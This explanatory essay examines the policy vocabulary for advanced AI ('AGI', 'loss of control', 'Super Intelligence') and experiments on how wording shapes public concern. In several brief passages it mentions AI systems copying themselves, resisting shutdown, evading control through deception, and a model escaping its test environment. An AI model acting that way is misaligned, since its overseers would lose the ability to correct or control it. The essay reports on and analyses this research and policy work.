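English has separate terms for software with many uses ("general-purpose AI") and a machine as capable as a person ("artificial general intelligence"), but the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means universal or in general use, as in a part that fits many machines, so the whole phrase means something like "general AI".

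In April 2023, the Politburo, the inner leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The term can be translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". China's leaders appear to endorse the pursuit of human-level machines if the translator chooses "AGI", but only the technology behind ChatGPT, which was then five months old and widely discussed by governments, if the translator chooses "general-purpose AI".

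Other uses of the term support both readings. The following month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* and included large models among the technologies it meant, which suggests AI that already existed. But a research institute in the same city, founded in 2020 to work towards human-like general intelligence, uses the same words in its Chinese name to mean AGI. A translator has to decide from the surrounding text, and the Politburo's short statement provides little of it.

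The choice of translation can mislead readers outside China. An American official who reads that a Chinese city has set aside money for "AGI" may report a race to build superhuman machines, when the money is actually for hospital chatbots. The opposite error would hide a real programme to reach human-level AI. The same confusion can arise between European languages. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an English-language article from a German publisher, uses the phrase "general artificial intelligence" for general-purpose AI, although the report it describes is about systems already in use.

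### "Loss of control" in the international reports

The report that heise online covered is part of a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered only general-purpose AI because that type's capabilities had advanced particularly fast. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added a second reason, that companies had deployed it widely. Both reasons concern AI that already exists, so the reports could define their subject without arguing about AGI.

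They discussed the most alarming possibility under the heading "loss of control". The interim edition used the term for future scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" general-purpose AI, even once it was clearly causing harm. It reported "broad consensus" that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but said experts disagreed about how plausible such scenarios were, when they might occur and how hard they would be to prevent.

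The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the phrase "loss of control" and classifies it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, which is an undramatic category for something that might end in disaster. It also drops several subjects from the previous edition, including bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics who think talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms could cite this as an example, though according to the report, the narrower scope is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

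The neutral vocabulary seems to have helped people with opposing views work together. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AGI is not a milestone worth preparing for, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could escape human control. Sayash Kapoor is one of its writers. Roel Dobbe, the researcher who stopped using the phrase "AI safety" because he considered it tainted, reviewed it informally. They don't necessarily endorse every sentence, but it seems unlikely that the same group would have contributed to an "International AGI Report".

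The term "loss of control" also lets officials change their assessment as evidence comes in, without having to decide whether AGI has arrived. In 2024, the consensus was that no existing system could pose the risk. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed possible precursors that researchers were already testing for, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown. It also described early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern".

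The Singapore definition of loss of control, however, covers only cases where AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". An escape that engineers can reverse is a warning sign but doesn't meet the definition, so officials who wait for a confirmed case are waiting for one they can't easily undo. The term "loss of control" also leaves out dangers that arise while people remain in charge. Gubrud's main fear in 1997 was that hostile states would turn AI on each other, which could happen even if each state kept full control of its machines.

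### From safety to security

In 2025, Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

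Kyle's department said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new American name contains neither "safety" nor "security", though the centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

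Ministers in both countries were distancing themselves from arguments about what AI systems should be allowed to say. "Safety" had come to include bias and offensive content, and they explicitly disowned those parts. Neither announcement rejected AGI. The new names reflected the dispute over speech and are not proof that governments had stopped believing in catastrophic risk.

The names are also an unreliable guide to what each institute studies. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, five months after it dropped "safety" from its name. The names do fit the work in South Korea and the United States. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's institute, which still has "safety" in its name, includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American centre concentrates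 on weapons and cyber risks.

The White House was more openly dismissive of AGI itself. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI, an omission the CNAS commentary had welcomed, but it did call for research on how to understand and control AI systems. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, David Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, since no company's model had pulled ahead of the others by improving itself. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it had effectively been proven wrong.

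Sacks had some evidence that no single system had begun to improve itself explosively, since several companies' models were then about equally good. But companies in a close race can still reach human-level AI, and may reach it sooner. Both advisers also drew a long-term conclusion from one product launch, and little more than a year later AI had proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

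The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", large models that seriously threaten national security or public health and safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition didn't mention AGI, but it covered much of what people fear from it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

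Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model". The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what level of performance makes a model "covered". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level. Developers may choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

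For assessing cyber capabilities, the test has clear advantages over a test for AGI, because someone can run it and the result bears directly on whether a power company's network is in danger. But it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at deceiving its supervisors but mediocre at hacking would have met Biden's definition and would not meet Trump's. Because the test is classified, outsiders also can't tell how much it measures.

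The drafters didn't say why they chose the term, but they did say that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and a category limited to hacking affects fewer models than a broad one would. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and gave agencies 60 days to define it. The briefing also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

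The concern with control survived in a memorandum on AI for national security, which Trump issued three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires that the systems agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government had set no such condition for the AI that companies sell. In September, a further order renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", which showed that this White House was not avoiding grand terms.

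### Official texts that use the words

Other American documents had used the term AGI for some time. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before China did. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and able to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners found the term respectable enough for the first recommendation in their annual report, where they treated AGI as a prize and argued for developing it faster.

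Congress used the term the following year in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee was to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that approach or achieve AGI, study what rivals were doing, and consider how people would keep such systems under control. These tasks combine the commission's interest in competition with the worry about control that Britain had expressed in 2021. The committee is a small commitment by the Pentagon's standards, but it gave specific officials the job of thinking about AGI.

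Some legislators have used the term "superintelligence" instead. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing before release. It defined artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

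By the usual definitions, the second feature describes AGI, not superintelligence. The US-China Commission set a higher standard for AGI than the senators set for superintelligence. If both definitions became law, a system could be a superintelligence under one statute but fall short of AGI under the other. This potential conflict makes the lawyers' preference for narrower terms seem more sensible.

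Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose a more dramatic word than the commission did, but their definition is more practical. It includes autonomy and the possible evasion of control, the traits that would make such a system dangerous, while the commission's definition covers only ability.

### What vocabulary reveals about belief

In his Munich speech, Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name but also warned that losing control of advanced AI, and AGI in particular, would be catastrophic. Readers might wrongly infer from the new name alone that the minister no longer worried about the danger, or from the warning alone that he was about to expand "AI safety".

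Drafters may also avoid a word for professional reasons. LawAI points out that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may not be the meaning experts intended. A lawyer who strikes "AGI" from a bill may expect AGI by 2030 but not want a judge to have to define it. When dozens of governments negotiate a text, the final wording is what none of them refused to sign, so readers can't tell from it what any one delegation believed.

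Some evidence also suggests that policymakers don't generally dislike comparing machines with people. LawAI cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that definitions of AI based on human-like performance were more common among policymakers, while definitions based on technical function were more common among AI researchers. The research concerned "AI" rather than "AGI", but it makes it less likely that officials avoid "AGI" merely because it compares machines with people.

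A document's requirements are usually better evidence of official concern than its terminology. The EU's code requires companies to spend money assessing loss of control, so officials presumably thought the risk justified the expense. Requirements can still be misread, though. Trump rescinded Biden's order as a whole, so the removal of its clause on evading human control doesn't prove that anyone objected to that clause.

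Drafts and marginal comments would reveal more, but governments seldom publish them. The British scientists who advised in 2023 against focusing on AGI are unusual because they wrote down their reasons.

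## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the executive branch's name for all artificial intelligence (The White House, 2026). Governments that changed their vocabulary for advanced AI had usually chosen milder words than "AGI", but the United States chose a stronger one. People who fear human extinction from AI had long used "superintelligence" for the systems they feared most, but the order uses the word without that meaning.

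### A week from speech to order

Trump announced the change on 22 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and hoped documents around the world would adopt the new name. In the same speech, he compared warnings that AI might kill everyone to a "hoax" and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He clearly hadn't chosen the term because he accepted the warnings about superintelligence. Walker found it unclear whether Trump had the established concept in mind.

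Trump also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on a name. "Superior intelligence" won at least one early poll, but "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a later one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order mentions no other consultation.

On the day the order was signed, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", before the term had a legal definition. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had avoided the term "AGI" partly because of its associations with science fiction.

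The order justifies the new name by what AI can now do. It describes technologies that "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and frontier systems that do much more than imitate human thinking (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told Newsweek that the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) gives a less flattering motive, the fear among leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley that public anger about AI and data centres would hold the industry back.

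The White House was looking for a name that people would like, and none of these reasons has to do with danger. The British scientists who preferred "frontier AI" in 2023, by contrast, had started by asking which systems could do serious harm.

### What agencies must rename

Federal agencies must use the new name in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, as far as the law allows. This applies to new material, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless they are amended.

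The order exempts statutes because the president can largely decide how his own agencies communicate but can't rewrite a law that Congress has passed. The order also doesn't require businesses, researchers or journalists to stop saying "AI", as Silverman (2026) points out in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*.

Trump has pressed them to stop using "AI" anyway. On 8 October he warned that the White House would treat anyone who refused the new term as an "ENEMY", but did not explain what that would involve. On 27 October he asked when the Wall Street Journal would start using "SI", and announced that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" "AI" in all relevant documents.

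### Why tax software counts as Super Intelligence

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". That definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to produce options.

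Suppose a tax office has a program that picks out returns for audit. People have given it the objective of finding mistakes. It analyses the results of past audits, builds a model from them, and recommends new returns that resemble the faulty ones. When an auditor opens one of those returns, the recommendation has influenced a real environment. The program meets every part of the definition, although it can only sort tax returns and may do that less well than an experienced auditor. Under the order, the tax office should describe the program as Super Intelligence in its next annual report, and a parks agency should do the same for software that predicts next weekend's visitor numbers.

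The definition sets no minimum level of ability and does not compare machines with people. This fits badly with the order's reasoning, which is about "today's frontier systems". By contrast, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed the same month, covers only systems that at least match people across a broad range of tasks or could plan to disempower humanity.

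Borrowing the old definition had practical advantages. Wiley notes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers, so no one's legal duties change immediately. A definition with a high threshold would also have left the tax program without an official name, since agencies are supposed to stop calling it AI.

The borrowed definition may be temporary. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to existing laws that mention AI. The deadline was 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by early December, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition and mentions no replacement, though Kratsios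 may have submitted a proposal privately.

Congress must approve whatever he proposes before it becomes law. If he sets a high threshold, agencies will need another name for most of what they now call Super Intelligence. If he keeps the present scope, he will be asking Congress to write into law a meaning that hardly anyone used before September.

### Two names on the same page

By December, federal officials were "mostly compliant", in Giella's words, but both names were in use. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, an agreement on the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Even the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming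 has menu links to "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

This is weak evidence of resistance, because Giella doesn't describe any official who refused to use the new term. People who maintain thousands of web pages may not have reached them all. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has said it is working to update its communications. One of the energy projects is called AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", and would need a new acronym if the department renamed it.

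Companies are adapting their language to their audience. Some of their representatives told Lawler they would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and others didn't expect the term to spread beyond such settings. A lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP report, said insisting on "AI" "isn't a fight you need to pick". OpenAI also adapted its language for Congress in 2018, but it chose a milder term.

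Nvidia's Jensen Huang has gone further than most in adopting the new term. He calls data centres "super intelligence factories", and when he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and promised to "get good at this". In a YouGov poll taken that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

### Objections from California, Congress and academics

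Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed a contrary order on 30 September, one day after Trump's (WORLD, *Dueling Trump, Newsom executive orders spar over tech terminology*, 2026). Under it, "artificial intelligence" remains the term state agencies use, "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

Dickey expects the divergence to create work for companies, which must now keep track of two sets of terms that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. A firm in Sacramento might sell the same scheduling program to a state hospital as AI and to a federal one as Super Intelligence. For now, its lawyers can treat the two names as synonyms, but they would have to check again if Congress adopted a new definition.

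Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had asked AI campaigners to name a specific harm, objected to the order on 1 December. He wanted to reserve the term for systems that deserved it, and guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't bind his colleagues, but Congress writes the statutes, which the order leaves unchanged.

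The AFP report quoted two academics. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thought the new name mischaracterized the technology and was unlikely to win people over. He argued that if "artificial" already frightened people, "super" would sound much worse. Researchers can test that prediction in experiments. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, said that "super intelligence" implies going beyond human intelligence, not merely simulating it.

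Two commentators objected on other grounds. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, thinks that people already emphasize the "intelligence" in AI too much and the "artifice" too little, and that the new name would make this worse. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that "super intelligence" was never a neutral term, because optimists associate it with abundance and others with extinction. In his view, Trump has entered the debate about where AI will lead, whether or not he meant to.

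AI scientists have been less prominent in this dispute. Some people in the industry still use "superintelligence" in its established sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, evidently did so when he recently warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are. Meta has nevertheless used the president's term in its communications.

### Has the word become ordinary?

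Campaigners who want officials to discuss superintelligence could welcome the order. In 2016 a White House committee noted that the worst scenario had long been a subject of science fiction. Ten years later, the White House has launched a Super Intelligence competition for children. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump's proposed "AI Force" became the "Super Intelligence Force", and that its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary. Civil servants can now use the term in a memo's heading without seeming odd, and may get into trouble if they leave it out.

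"Artificial intelligence" was once an awkward name too, and many scientists disliked it. In 1969 Herbert Simon could say only that it might "prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". Some machine-learning researchers still avoided it decades later. The term is now so common that a president has resorted to threats to make people stop using it.

But "superintelligence" was losing its fringe reputation before the order. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had put it in a 2025 bill, and Meta had used it as a brand. The order may also have tied the word to one party. One of Lawler's sources compared it to Trump's "Gulf of America", a name that many oil executives adopted and the Associated Press rejected. If "Super Intelligence" becomes a sign of loyalty to the president, his opponents will have a new reason to avoid it, as the reactions of two prominent Democrats suggest.

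Officials could also get used to the name without taking the danger any more seriously. An official who writes "Super Intelligence" in a report on tax audits, for example, is using a new name for familiar software. Nothing reported from the order's first ten weeks shows that officials have become more willing to discuss losing control of AI.

### Is there still a word for the dangerous case?

The less hopeful reading is that the order leaves officials without a clear word for a warning. An engineer at the Department of Energy might write, "We should not connect Super Intelligence to reactor controls." Under the order's definition, this would rule out even a simple program that predicts when a pump will fail, while under the usual definition it is a warning about machines far more capable than any expert. A colleague couldn't tell which the engineer meant, especially in a meeting, where the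 capital letters can't be heard. Trump ran into the same difficulty on 4 December, when he praised the technology as "super", then added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be careful.

The term "Super Intelligence" could also confuse foreign readers, just as *tongyong rengong zhineng* can confuse Americans. A Chinese official who reads that the Department of Energy is paying for "Super Intelligence" might report a government programme to build superhuman machines, even though part of the money is for research on chemical separation.

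This argument rests mainly on the definition, since none of the coverage describes an official who misunderstood a warning because of the new name. Officials also have other terms. Trump's June order on cyber risks uses "covered frontier model", "loss of control" doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence", and the statute that created the Pentagon's AGI committee keeps its wording. An engineer can write "a system that could override its operators", which is more useful than either sense of "superintelligence". Losing the word may therefore matter little in a technical memo but more in a speech or a headline, where there is room for only one term.

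Both readings could be right, because the term may become respectable by ceasing to mean anything alarming. One renaming isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger, or whether either is large. In the same month, OpenAI announced "the AGI era", researchers at leading companies warned of extinction, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. Any of these could have changed how officials talked. California's agencies kept the old name, so they offer a rough comparison. Researchers could count how often state and federal agencies wrote about loss of control before and after 29 September, but they would have to account for the two groups' different duties and politically opposed leaders.

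## Experiments on whether wording changes concern

Nobody can isolate the effect that renaming AI had, but researchers can test wording in experiments. They randomly split people into groups, show each group a different word or message, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the text.

### "Artificial intelligence" or "computer program"

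In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested ten names for software that makes or supports decisions. In their first experiment, 397 English speakers, most of them British, each saw one name and nothing else about the system. They rated the system from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how competent it was and how easily people could control it.

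In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In some stories a system assigned Chris to check part of a machine, and in others it judged his work from recordings of his calls with customers. For each task, the stories differed only in the system's name, except that some had a human manager instead. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system to do the job well. The Volkswagen Foundation, the German Research Foundation and the German research ministry funded the research.

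These are the average ratings for the six names that appeared in both experiments:

| Name | Controllable (1–5) | Competent (1–5) | Trusted to judge Chris's work (1–7) | Trusted to assign maintenance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.64 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
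| Robot | 3.93 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.43 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

The name changed people's answers, but not in a consistent direction. People thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a "computer program". They trusted "artificial intelligence" least and a "sophisticated statistical model" most to judge Chris's work, although both names could describe the same software. But they trusted the statistical model least to assign maintenance. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher for assigning maintenance than for judging Chris's work.

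In the first experiment, participants also rated whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no detectable difference to these ratings. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a person led participants to treat every name as "not a human". If so, the word "AGI" might matter less when a definition accompanies it, because most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. The researchers also expect names to matter less when people know how a system works or how accurate it is, which a good briefing tells officials.

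### Does reading about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain.

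The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across subjects.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

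The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

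One result did hint that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce the drop and instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

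This is good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But a participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, while legislators with limited time have to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes drew a similarly limited conclusion in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

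The experiments also varied the subject people read about rather than the name for it, so they can't show whether a warning about "AGI" works better or worse than the same warning about "advanced AI".

### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners mainly want to know which messages make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously but argue that campaigners should talk to the public about everyday harms.

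The study tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs came first overall, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

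This method measures how messages compare with each other. A message can rank last and still raise concern in someone who reads it alone, but the researchers couldn't check this without a control group. Three messages are also few for judging a whole theme, and a single message about an AI therapist making someone doubt reality sharply lowered the mental health average. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced, but they didn't test either explanation.

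The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons can also kill huge numbers of people, so the scale of the disaster may not be what puts respondents off. They may respond better to a danger they can picture. Ted Lieu, similarly, was willing to legislate on nuclear weapons but wanted to know what harm a law on frontier models would prevent.

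Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of the argument may matter too. In July and August 2026 the firm held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment, and only then future catastrophes. It reports that this sequence worked with men and women on both sides, but focus groups can't show that the same points in another order would have done worse.

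In its first study of news coverage, described in *Paper summary*, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI and human extinction. The Observatory is a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risks by informing the public. Participants' awareness of the risk rose, and they generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. This is some evidence that the messenger matters, although trust in an outlet doesn't measure how much it changes people's minds.

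A follow-up study asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a media item. *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the median rose by more than 2.5 points after an item from the Economist. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by only 0.31 on a ten-point scale, and even that increase was uncertain. The two studies asked different questions, and a whole article should have more effect than a few headlines. But some of the gap probably comes from the before-and-after design, because people who answer the same question before and after an alarming article can guess what the researchers hope to find. The follow-up study had no comparison group to show how much this mattered.

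The same doubt applies to a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed after about three minutes of educational material, and 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, while 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

Opposing arguments can cancel such gains. AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of AI researchers, tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, the arguments raised estimates of existential risk by an average of 1.3%. When people also saw counterarguments, more lowered their estimates than raised them. Answers also depended on whether people responded with a slider, buttons or a text box. Officials usually hear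 from both sides, so tests that present only one probably overstate how much a briefing can raise their concern.

A master's student at Oxford compared emotional appeals in a study of 1,200 Americans. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports that fear and a credible message mattered most in making people see AI as risky. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. If officials respond similarly, a campaigner may gain more from explaining what a law would do than from finding a better name for the danger.

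None of these tests gave people the same warning under the names "AGI", "superintelligence" and "advanced AI".

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Researchers have compared names for the climate problem much more thoroughly than names for AI risk. In 2002, Frank Luntz, an adviser to American conservatives, recommended that they say "climate change" because it was "less frightening" than "global warming".

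*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a 2009 experiment on 2,267 members of an American online panel. Among Republicans, 44.0% believed in the phenomenon when it was called "global warming" and 60.2% when it was called "climate change". Democrats hardly differed, at 86.9% and 86.4%. Using "climate change" therefore narrowed the gap between the parties from 42.9 percentage points to 26.2. The researchers suggest that a cold winter seems to contradict "warming" but is compatible with "change".

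One question also referred to the idea that the world's temperature had been "going up" and the other to the idea that it had been "changing", so people may have been responding to different claims. According to Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*, a later study focused on the label and still found an effect, though 65% of Republicans accepted that "global warming" was happening. Schuldt added that people who deny the problem to a pollster may partly be expressing their dislike of regulation, as could an official who calls AGI science fiction.

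Other researchers found much smaller effects. In 2014, Gallup saw only modest differences between the terms across parties and ideologies. In *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, Soutter and Mottus (2020) repeated the 2009 experiment with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the wording no longer had a significant effect. Conservatives in all three countries still believed in the problem less than liberals did under either term. The journalist Jesse Singal suggests that wording matters less once an issue becomes political, because people then feel threatened by the idea of holding the "wrong" view.

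The largest of these tests was a 2021 telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. The Hungarian innovation ministry and the Századvég Foundation, a research institute, paid for it. Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023), in *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, found that using "climate change" instead of "global warming" raised belief that the problem existed by 0.06 points on a four-point scale and lowered estimates of its harm by 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The wording made no detectable difference to how worried people were. Left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted much alike.

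These effects are too small to matter much in practice, but they point in opposite directions. A milder term might persuade more people that a problem is real while making it sound less serious. Officials who replace "AGI" with "advanced AI" could face the same trade-off, and a test would need to measure both belief and concern to detect it.

Stronger words don't seem to make people more willing to act. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* describes tests of ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global boiling", on 6,132 people in two experiments, one across 63 countries and the other in the United States. Most participants were willing to act, and the choice of term had no effect. In another American experiment, quoted in Legal Planet's *A crisis in climate communications* (2025), the choice of term affected concern more than support for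 policies, and political ideology had a stronger effect than the terms.

A dramatic term can also make its user look worse. Grist reports that in one study "climate emergency" made news organizations seem slightly less trustworthy. The content of a story may matter more than its label. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that when researchers showed people news posts about the climate, whether the posts emphasized harm or solutions made more difference than whether they said "crisis", "emergency" or "change".

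Climate research may not predict how people will react to "AGI", because people had years to form firm opinions about the climate before most of these tests. Many people have thought much less about AGI, so wording may still influence them, as it influenced Republicans in 2009. A new term may come too late to help with officials who have already taken sides.

### Why officials may react differently

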